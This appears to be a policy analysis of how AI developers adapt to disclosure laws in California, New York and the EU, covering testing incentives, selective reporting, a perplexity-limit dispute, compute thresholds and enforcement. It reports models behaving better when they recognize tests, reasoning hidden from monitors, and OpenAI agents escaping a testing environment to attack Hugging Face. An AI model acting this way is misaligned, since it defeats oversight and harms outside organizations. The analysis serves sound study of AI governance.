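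From 2028, annual audits in Illinois will cover a developer's internal controls as well as its compliance with the state's act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An auditor could discover that a developer had skipped a promised test, but would have less reason to object if the developer had never promised it.

The EU AI Act requires testing, including adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a model behave dangerously. A developer that sells the same model in Europe and America therefore has to produce results whatever American laws require, which weakens the case that those laws will discourage testing. The European duty does less to ensure testing of models that a company never intends to sell.

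Some details of the American laws also give developers less reason to avoid learning about incidents. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. According to the New York State Senate's text, that state's 72-hour deadline can also start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer there can't delay a report by refusing to acknowledge what the evidence clearly shows, though it could still monitor its models less closely.

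Both states' incident-reporting rules exempt deception that a test was designed to provoke, which also helps. Without this exemption, a developer that looked hard for deceptive behavior could have to file more incident reports than one that didn't look.

### Test results as evidence in court

A developer that never publishes a result may still worry about lawsuits, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

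These suits concern harm to individual users rather than the catastrophes that the disclosure laws cover, but they illustrate the worry. An internal test that found a danger could help plaintiffs show that the company knew about it, though a record of careful testing could also help the company's defense.

Suppose a company's model has a 20 percent chance of a hidden fault that would lead to a lawsuit. The company would pay $50 million if it hadn't known about the fault, and $100 million if it had known and done nothing. A free test would reveal the fault. If the repair costs $30 million, testing reduces the company's expected cost from $10 million to $6 million. If the repair costs $80 million, testing raises the expected cost to $16 million, so the company is better off not testing.

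The incentive disappears if courts don't accept ignorance as an excuse. If the company had to pay $100 million either way, skipping the test would cost it $20 million on average, so it would test in both cases. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion about strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers know the firm will compensate them, so they don't need to know the risk, and a duty to disclose it no longer affects how much the firm tests.

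Polinsky and Shavell find that a duty to disclose discourages testing under a negligence rule, where a firm pays damages only if it was careless, just as it does without liability. Their model assumes that courts set the right standard of care and that firms meet it, so it leaves out cases where a test result makes a firm look careless.

American courts have often refused to treat a failure to test as a separate wrong. Bexis (2010), on a blog about drug and medical device law, collected such cases. In one from 1972, Iowa's supreme court overturned a verdict against the maker of a rope sling, saying that testing mattered only if there was substantial evidence of a defect. In a Kansas case about an anesthetic, the court treated the failure to warn properly as the defect. Bexis calls the idea of a separate duty to test "misbegotten" and set out to find courts that rejected it, so the list is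 one-sided. Still, the cases show that a company isn't automatically liable for lacking test results, though it can be liable for a defective product whether or not it tested.

### Why developers test anyway

Developers need many of these tests to build their products. A company that wants its model to write better software has to measure that skill, and much of the same skill helps with hacking. Product development gives companies less reason to test for skill at designing biological weapons, because few customers will pay for it. Companies also have less product-related reason to test whether a model deceives its developer, although a company that relies on AI agents for its own research has good reason to check.

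Outsiders can test a model too. The National Law Review describes how independent laboratories and campaign groups test consumer products, including children's toothpaste and smartwatch bands, and how class actions follow when they report contamination. A manufacturer that expects outside testing has a reason to test first, since skipping the tests won't keep a problem hidden for long.

Outsiders also test AI models after release, as when the British government tested Mythos Preview. But they can't test a model as freely as they can test toothpaste. A public model may refuse to answer an outsider's questions about biological weapons, and outsiders can't test an internal model at all unless the developer cooperates. Outside testing is therefore least able to replace a developer's own tests of dangerous capabilities and internal models, which are the tests that matter most.

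Disclosure laws can also make it legally risky to skip tests. California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that called its model safe without checking might struggle to show that its statement was reasonable, though it could avoid this problem by saying less.

There is no well-known case of an AI developer testing less because it had to disclose the results. Such a case would be hard to spot, because a company that skips a test has no result to withhold. Employees would be the most likely to know, but they would usually have no violation to report if the company had never promised to run the test.

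## How developers adapt to reporting measures, thresholds and deadlines

A developer that runs its tests and reports on them can still choose which results to publish and how to describe them. It may also be able to keep a model outside the law's scope or delay the event that triggers a report. People and companies in other industries have done all of these things, sometimes with worse outcomes than if nobody had published anything.

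### Surgeons and nursing homes under scrutiny

At the end of 1990, New York State began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients, first by hospital and later by surgeon. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases would not look bad. The policy seemed to work well. State researchers reported that New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992.

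Surgeons could also lower their reported death rates by choosing lower-risk patients. Suppose two patients have the same age and diagnosis, so a statistician predicts a 4 percent risk of death for each. A surgeon who has examined them knows that the true risks are 2 percent and 6 percent. If the surgeon operates only on patients like the first, he or she will report half the expected death rate without operating any better.

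Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behavior among elderly heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery. Because surgeons don't choose who has a heart attack, their selection of patients for surgery can't explain a change in the health of the whole group. The study compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, before and after the two states introduced report cards.

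Surgery shifted toward healthier people. Relative to other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania had hospital costs about 4 to 5 percent lower in the year before their operations, which suggests they were less ill. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall costs rose and health got worse, particularly among sicker patients. In a 1996 survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Dranove and colleagues studied only the first few years, and better risk adjustment might have reduced the harm later.

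Nursing homes were less able to choose easy cases, but they could choose how to divide their staff's limited time. In November 2002 the US government began publishing scores for every nursing home on ten measures of care, such as how many residents had pressure sores. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that homes improved on the published measures while their care got worse in areas the measures did not cover.

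*Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (Werner, Konetzka and Kruse, 2009) reported more encouraging results. Unscored care in nursing homes improved on average, with the largest gains in homes that did well on the published measures, but it stayed the same or got worse in low-scoring homes. Perhaps well-run homes improve their care generally, while struggling homes move their few staff to the care that is scored. If AI developers respond in the same way, published scores will be least trustworthy at companies with few safety staff.

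### Choosing which results to show

AI developers have already improved their scores by choosing which ones to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site ranks models by these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

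A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score can benefit from luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the best of them will score about 20 points above their true level. Singh and colleagues found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which can help a company train models to win there. In one experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar questions. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that new votes after a model's release correct scores that were initially inflated by luck.

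Companies want their models to score high on writing software but usually low on helping with biological weapons. A developer can get a low score without reporting anything false by testing the model less thoroughly. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each dangerous task on any attempt. An evaluator who gives it one attempt per task will report that it solved about 10 percent of them, while one who gives it ten will report that it solved about 65 percent at least once. Both figures are accurate, but a determined attacker would probably make more than one attempt.

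Developers can also choose whether to report test results from before or after they apply safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that leading companies rarely tested models at both stages, and that either result could mislead by itself. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 60 of 100 dangerous questions before its developer trains it to refuse, and to 2 afterwards. Readers who see only the second figure can't tell how much harm a thief could do by stealing the model and removing the refusals. If they see only the first, they will overestimate the danger to the public from the released product.

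The same paper found that companies often reported results too vaguely to guide policy. Employers have similarly disclosed pay ranges so wide that job seekers learn almost nothing from them. Netflix advertised a software engineering job at $90,000 to $900,000 a year. In 2022 Citigroup listed a job in New York at $0 to $2 million, which it blamed on a technical fault.

A safety framework can be just as broad. A developer might promise "proportionate measures where appropriate", a commitment that is almost impossible to break, instead of promising to delay a release until outside testers fail in at least 99 of 100 attempts to get past its safeguards. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a related "specification gap" in laws on training data, between what lawmakers want to achieve and what the laws require companies to disclose.

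Requiring developers to report more exact numbers won't fix misleading test results if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A developer that keeps adjusting a model until it scores well may unintentionally produce one that behaves well mainly in tests, which would distort its report.

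### A proposed speed limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began a dispute over **perplexity**, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model always gives the correct next word a 50 percent chance, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely words. If it always gives that word a 25 percent chance, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 0.69 in the first case and 1.39 in the second.

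Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. The measurement therefore doesn't include what the model gains in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems and giving helpful answers.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models, which it had tested on code excluded from their training, even though the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that.

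Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a similar call for agreed limits a week later.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. The first was that loss misses progress from reinforcement learning. The figures behind this objection appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the exchange by the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

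| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out the same pattern in GPT-4o and o3. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure leaves out advances made after pretraining.

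Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse with little harm to their business, because customers don't buy models for their loss. Companies could, for example, change how they finish pretraining or train for a slightly different goal. By contrast, to lower its score on a broad test of the finished model, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that sometimes appears. A company could achieve much the same effect with a single rare symbol. If the symbol makes up one in a thousand items of text and the model gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the loss rises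 by about 0.045, which is more than the entire 0.029 difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger unreleased model from November.

An auditor would catch such a crude trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate research. Larsen and colleagues therefore propose that auditors read the training code and data and try to bring out any hidden abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into units differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare even if everyone is honest.

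The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and a badly designed reward in one can teach a model to misbehave. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

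Kaplan also compared four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. Those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in Anthropic's automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan accepts that this is weak evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so its better score may partly reflect behavior it shows only in tests. Stronger pretraining may also let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it.

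The first two objections are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but it could still be used alongside other measures. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think even the simple limit would be worth having because it would slow development. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

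OpenAI and Anthropic have so far published their losses as evidence of progress, so they have little reason to make the figures look bad. A binding limit would give them a reason to do so. Developers would probably report more honestly under a law that required the same figures but attached no consequences to them, though officials could do less with the information.

### Staying below the threshold

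A developer doesn't need to distort its results if the law doesn't apply to it. Colorado requires any employer with at least one worker in the state to put salaries in job advertisements. Some national companies responded by advertising remote jobs open to people anywhere in the United States except Colorado. The state has less than 2 percent of the country's population, so they gave up few applicants. State officials then said that employers with staff in Colorado had to list pay even for jobs that excluded Coloradans.

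AI developers would give up much more by avoiding California and New York. In the closest parallel, Meta decided in July 2024 to withhold image-handling models from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. Meta's main concern was data protection law rather than the disclosure of safety tests.

The American AI laws also set thresholds of 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in revenue. There is good evidence that companies deliberately stay below such limits when they benefit from it. After 2002, American companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares were exempt for several years from a costly audit of their internal controls. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash and announced more bad news than similar non-exempt companies.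 These actions helped keep their market value down.

An AI developer slightly above the computing threshold could get under it while making its model only slightly worse. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was inversely proportional to training compute raised to the power of 0.05. By that rule, cutting a planned training run from 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁶ would raise the loss by less than 1 percent. Computing used to run experiments or generate training text also seems to fall outside California's total, so a developer could shift some of its computing to those uses.

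More efficient training can also keep models below a compute threshold, even when developers aren't trying to avoid it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who disclosed this, credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. A commenter replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

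If many of Anthropic's models fall below California's compute threshold, those models would not require a transparency report, though the company would still count as a frontier developer. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. The public would lose more information if a more secretive company became as efficient. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶ next year and a third of that the year after. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

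No AI developer is known to have reduced a training run to avoid a disclosure law, but outsiders would struggle to spot such a case because most companies keep their computing totals secret. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, the European figure. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, and said the higher threshold was the only reason the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

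Because the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a company that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing escapes them, however capable its models are. A company with growing sales is unlikely to hold them back to stay under the threshold, since it would lose far more in revenue than it saved on reports. But the test uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing developer can have up to a year after crossing the threshold before those duties begin.

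### Whether small developers bear the burden

Legislators included the revenue test partly to protect small companies. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that disclosure duties hurt start-ups most. A large company already has lawyers and policy staff who can check a report for errors, while a start-up may have to take engineers away from its product. Perault expects this to leave the industry with fewer, larger companies in the long term. Perault writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that has an interest in the question because it invests in start-ups.

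A fixed compliance cost would burden small companies most under a law that covered every developer. If compliance costs $3 million a year, it takes 15 percent of the revenue of a company earning $20 million, 0.6 percent at $500 million and 0.015 percent at $20 billion. However, the three state laws impose their most expensive duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and no duties at all on a company that has never trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so very few start-ups can afford one, and those that can should be able to pay for a report.

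Perault's argument is stronger against proposals that cover ordinary software companies or require different disclosures in every state. Perault would instead have developers of base models publish a short fact sheet, listing details such as the release date, supported languages and possibly scores on standard benchmarks. The sheet would cost little to produce and be easy for customers to use. But officials would learn almost nothing from it about catastrophic risk, and companies that could compete on only a few standard scores would have an even stronger reason to train their models to raise them.

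### Reports that fall due at release

The three states had practical reasons to make transparency reports due by the day of release. Developers already wrote system cards at that point, and customers need the information when they start using a model.

A reporting deadline tied to a model's release falls when the company is in the greatest hurry. If a missing report holds up a launch, managers will press staff to finish it quickly, even if the quality suffers. Safety researchers may then spend their time rushing out a document when they could do more good elsewhere. The pressure to hurry existed before the laws. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, whereas one GPT-4 tester had been given six months.

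Drug regulation offers some evidence that deadlines affect quality. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has had to meet target dates for deciding on new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were several times as high for drugs approved in the two months before the deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The agency disputed the analysis. The agency was also a regulator making decisions under pressure, whereas an AI developer can usually postpone its own deadline by delaying the launch.

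A duty tied to release also directs attention away from internal deployment. By the time the public report is due, a company may have used the model for weeks to write code or run experiments. In that time, someone could have stolen the model, or it could have caused harm inside the company. If staff treat release as the start of risk, they may neglect these earlier dangers. The states' confidential summaries of internal risk reduce this problem, but the public cannot read them.

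### Whether the duty keeps models inside companies

Most worryingly, a developer might keep a model internal to avoid reporting on it. It could still use the model to speed up its own research, and outsiders would know less about its progress than without the law.

For most commercial models, the incentive to avoid reporting by keeping the model internal looks too weak to prevent release. Suppose a release would earn a company $400 million, writing the report costs $2 million, and rivals' use of the information costs another $30 million. The company still gains $368 million by releasing the model. If the release would earn only $20 million, the same costs would give the company reason to keep the model internal. The reporting duty should therefore affect release decisions most for models with few likely customers, such as one that a company built mainly for its own research.

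Some very capable models remain internal. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, with capability scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Its best public model scored 179.4. A reporting duty that began only at release would not have covered any of the three unreleased models. The public learned of them because Kaplan chose to include them in a chart.

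The reasons companies and their staff give for holding models back have little to do with reporting requirements. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

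OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, so regulation may be part of the reason models stay internal. But a requirement to make a model safer is different from a requirement to publish a report about it. The Axios article is therefore evidence that models stay internal, but very little evidence that disclosure laws are the reason. Safety concerns and disclosure laws could still reinforce each other, because a company that already doubts whether a model is safe to sell has less to lose by keeping it internal and avoiding the report. Anthropic said, however, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

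### Other timetables and their costs

Lawmakers could tie reports to the calendar or to internal events instead of releases.

| When the report is due | Are unreleased models covered? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of release | No | Rushed work, and some reason to keep a model internal |
| Within a month after release | No | People use the model before they can read about it |
| Every three months | Yes, if the law says so | The report may describe an older, weaker model |
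| Before internal use | Yes | Slower research, and even more pressure to rush |
| When an internal model has been well ahead of public ones for a set time | Yes | Somebody has to measure the gap |

Quarterly public reports would be a reasonable default. Launches wouldn't have to wait for a report, so staff could spend longer writing it, and a company couldn't avoid reporting by keeping a model internal. But between reports, readers would have to judge new models by the results of older ones. Quarterly reporting works if AI improves slowly and companies choose safeguards strong enough for the models they expect to build over the next several months.

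Recent progress has been fast enough that a quarterly report could be badly out of date by the time the next one appears. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 10.5 points higher than its strongest in August, a bigger gap than the 9.5 points between its public models Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Monthly reports would be more current, but they would take more staff time and bring back some of the pressure to rush.

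A report before internal use would come early enough to prevent harm inside the company. However, developers often use a model while still training it, so it may be hard to say when internal use begins. Kaplan supports a version of this idea from Anthropic's chief executive, in which a company would wait some days after training a new model before using it for AI research. Evaluators could test the model in that time without delaying a launch, although a few days would allow only quick tests.

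Companies will resist publishing details of unreleased models because rivals could learn from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting companies delay publication by a few months, but this would remove much of the benefit of reporting on internal models while AI is improving this quickly.

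Developers could also report on the company as a whole instead of individual models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures don't depend on launch dates, and outside evaluators working within the company could check them.

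Such measures would still need careful definitions. A company might report that AI did 90 percent of the work if it counted lines of code, but 30 percent if it counted research decisions. A developer that wanted to appear cautious would prefer to count decisions. An auditor can require the developer to use the same method each time, so that readers can at least trust the trend. The auditor can also check whether the developer's rules for when to test and what to disclose make sense.

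## What the first AI disclosure laws have changed, and how to measure it

California's law has applied for eleven months and the EU's duties for sixteen. Developers publish the documents these laws call for, but many did so before the laws. The public learned of the most serious known incidents of 2026 mainly from OpenAI's own announcements and a lawsuit, not from reports that a disclosure law required.

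### What developers publish

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers, at least seven of which had one before California's law took effect. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the companies covered were "basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). Nobody seems to have counted the transparency reports issued under the law or checked them all for completeness. In Europe most of the documents go only to the AI Office, so outsiders can't check them.

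Zhu also measured how well developers explain changes to their frameworks by tracing individual commitments from one version to the next and looking for each material change in the developer's changelog or announcement. Eight revisions came with a changelog or announcement, but readers could not have identified 64 percent of the 392 material changes from these documents. For about half of the changes readers could not have identified, the developer mentioned the general subject, and for the rest it did not mention the subject at all.

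Developers were more open about improvements. Their accounts failed to identify 70 percent of weakened or removed commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed a numerical example (a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress) from one threshold. The percentages are approximate because AI models did much of the classification and only Zhu checked it independently.

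California's duty to justify changes has not visibly made these accounts more complete. Readers could not identify 60 percent of changes in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67 percent in the five afterwards. This increase doesn't show that the law made the accounts worse, because it could reflect chance or a change in the mix of companies. The average share per revision rose from 63 to 68 percent, but 16 of the 56 possible ways to assign three of the eight revisions to the earlier period would give a rise at least as large. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the only companies with revisions in both periods, the combined share rose only from 61 to 63 percent.

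xAI did not explain any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. California requires large developers to justify a "material modification" but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether xAI owed an explanation.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates developers on 100 indicators, from training data to a model's effects after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Changes in the indicators and the companies scored may explain part of the fall. All three editions came before California's law took effect, so they can provide only a baseline for measuring its effects. The index also provides little information about safety testing because, as *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out, it covers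 risk evaluations only in aggregate.

Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers had issued with their models, and interviewed developers about what they disclose. The interviews showed that developers often put off disclosures that neither helped customers adopt a product nor satisfied a regulation. The study covered subjects such as bias, environmental impact and the treatment of content moderators, not catastrophic risk, but it suggests that a law can lead developers to prioritize a subject, and perhaps to give less priority to subjects the law leaves out. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had already declined before the American laws.

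### The first alleged violations

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet the new legal requirements. In it, the company promises to assess each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, and each tier calls for particular safeguards.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law at least three times. The system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. But the Midas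 Project says that framework has no category for loss of control.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them or never assigned them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wanted stronger rules, had warned of this problem. The law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

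An earlier dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on February 5 after its own tests rated the model's cybersecurity risk "high". *they asked for regulation*, a critical blog post from controlplane-labs, calls this the law's first test and claims that the industry failed it within six weeks, but this is not an official finding. As of early December 2026, no fine under California's law or the EU duties has become public.

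Weak enforcement can make it cheaper for a developer to withhold information than to disclose it. Shen and colleagues make this point about laws on training data, where a developer may prefer a small penalty to publishing evidence of copyright violations. The same could happen with safety assessments. If a developer that leaves out an assessment has a 50 percent chance of paying California's maximum fine of $1 million, the omission costs it $500,000 on average. It would then save money by leaving out any assessment likely to add more than that to its costs in other lawsuits.

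### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later.

State officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in California's law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Even if the attack had qualified, the report would have gone to a state office in confidence.

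OpenAI published accounts of its agents' misbehavior anyway. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had described 19 cases by October 16. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that it had also sent notices to 100 outside organizations whose security its agents had bypassed or whose services they had harmed. Other laws or contracts may have required some of the notices, but none of the four AI laws required the public accounts.

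These disclosures were only partly voluntary. The victims already knew about some of the attacks, and California opened an investigation in September. Duball also mentions reports of a federal inquiry and a nonbinding agreement with the White House, in which OpenAI and other companies promised more internal oversight and independent audits. Any of these could have made OpenAI more open.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI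 replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The public learned the figure of 80 from a lawsuit, even though a law meant to reveal such risks was already in force. The gap between 19 and 80 doesn't prove that OpenAI hid 61 incidents, because one published case could include several losses of control.

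The suit could also change what other developers disclose. A company that carefully counts its incidents now risks giving the state a damaging number, which is a reason to count less carefully. But the allegations against OpenAI include withholding information, so rivals may decide that disclosing more is safer.

In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was already publishing incidents, so a wider reporting duty might be less of a burden for it than for a more secretive rival.

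The Carnegie study in which Ziosi took part concluded in November that California needs to strengthen the system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The Hugging Face attack is a clear example of the government receiving too little information about a serious incident.

Starting January 1, 2027, two state offices must publish annual figures on incidents and employee reports, without naming companies, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The incident count could be low even if much had gone wrong, since the attack on Hugging Face would not have counted. The number of employee reports will also be hard to interpret. Duball reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety employees, accusing them of sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they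 broke its policies, but other employees may still become more reluctant to talk to outsiders.

### Why the effects are hard to isolate

The pay study could compare thirteen states that passed laws at different times with others that had not. No similar comparison exists for AI, because California's law took effect on the same day for every developer it covers. These developers also sell much the same models worldwide, so a system card written for California serves people everywhere else too.

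There are also very few companies to compare. If a researcher compares three covered developers with three uncovered ones, there are only 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even the most extreme possible result would occur by chance one time in 20. With two companies in each group, it would occur one time in six.

The laws and company practices may have influenced each other, since legislators based many of the duties on what leading companies already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a "complex coevolution" between governments and companies. Developers also prepared early. Zhu found that the first version of Anthropic's legal compliance framework dates from December 2025, so a before-and-after comparison split at January would include a response to the law in its baseline.

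AI progress sped up in 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. Each of these events gave developers a reason to change their testing or disclosures, so if developers test more in late 2026 than in 2025, the law may not be the cause.

Even a perfect measure of a law's total effect would not separate the direct effect from the equilibrium effect. Arnold and colleagues found that wages rose even at firms that had always advertised their pay, which suggests a way to separate the two. Researchers could look at AI developers that already published detailed system cards. If these developers change their safeguards soon after a law forces a rival to publish for the first time, they are probably reacting to the rival. A lack of change would be evidence against an equilibrium effect.

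### Comparing promises before and after a law

If developers fear setting precedents, their promises should become vaguer once they are legally enforceable. Zhu's public dataset allows a rough test. In revisions before January 2026, 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere, compared with 72 percent afterwards. This counts slightly against the hypothesis, but twelve revisions are weak evidence.

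A better test would compare a company's legally binding framework with its voluntary policy on the same risk. Anthropic and OpenAI now have both. If the binding documents are at least as specific as the voluntary ones, fear of precedent probably isn't shaping them much. In one such comparison, OpenAI promised to assess loss of control in its binding Frontier Governance Framework but not in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. However, all four risks in the newer framework also appear in the EU's Code of Practice, so European rules may explain the difference.

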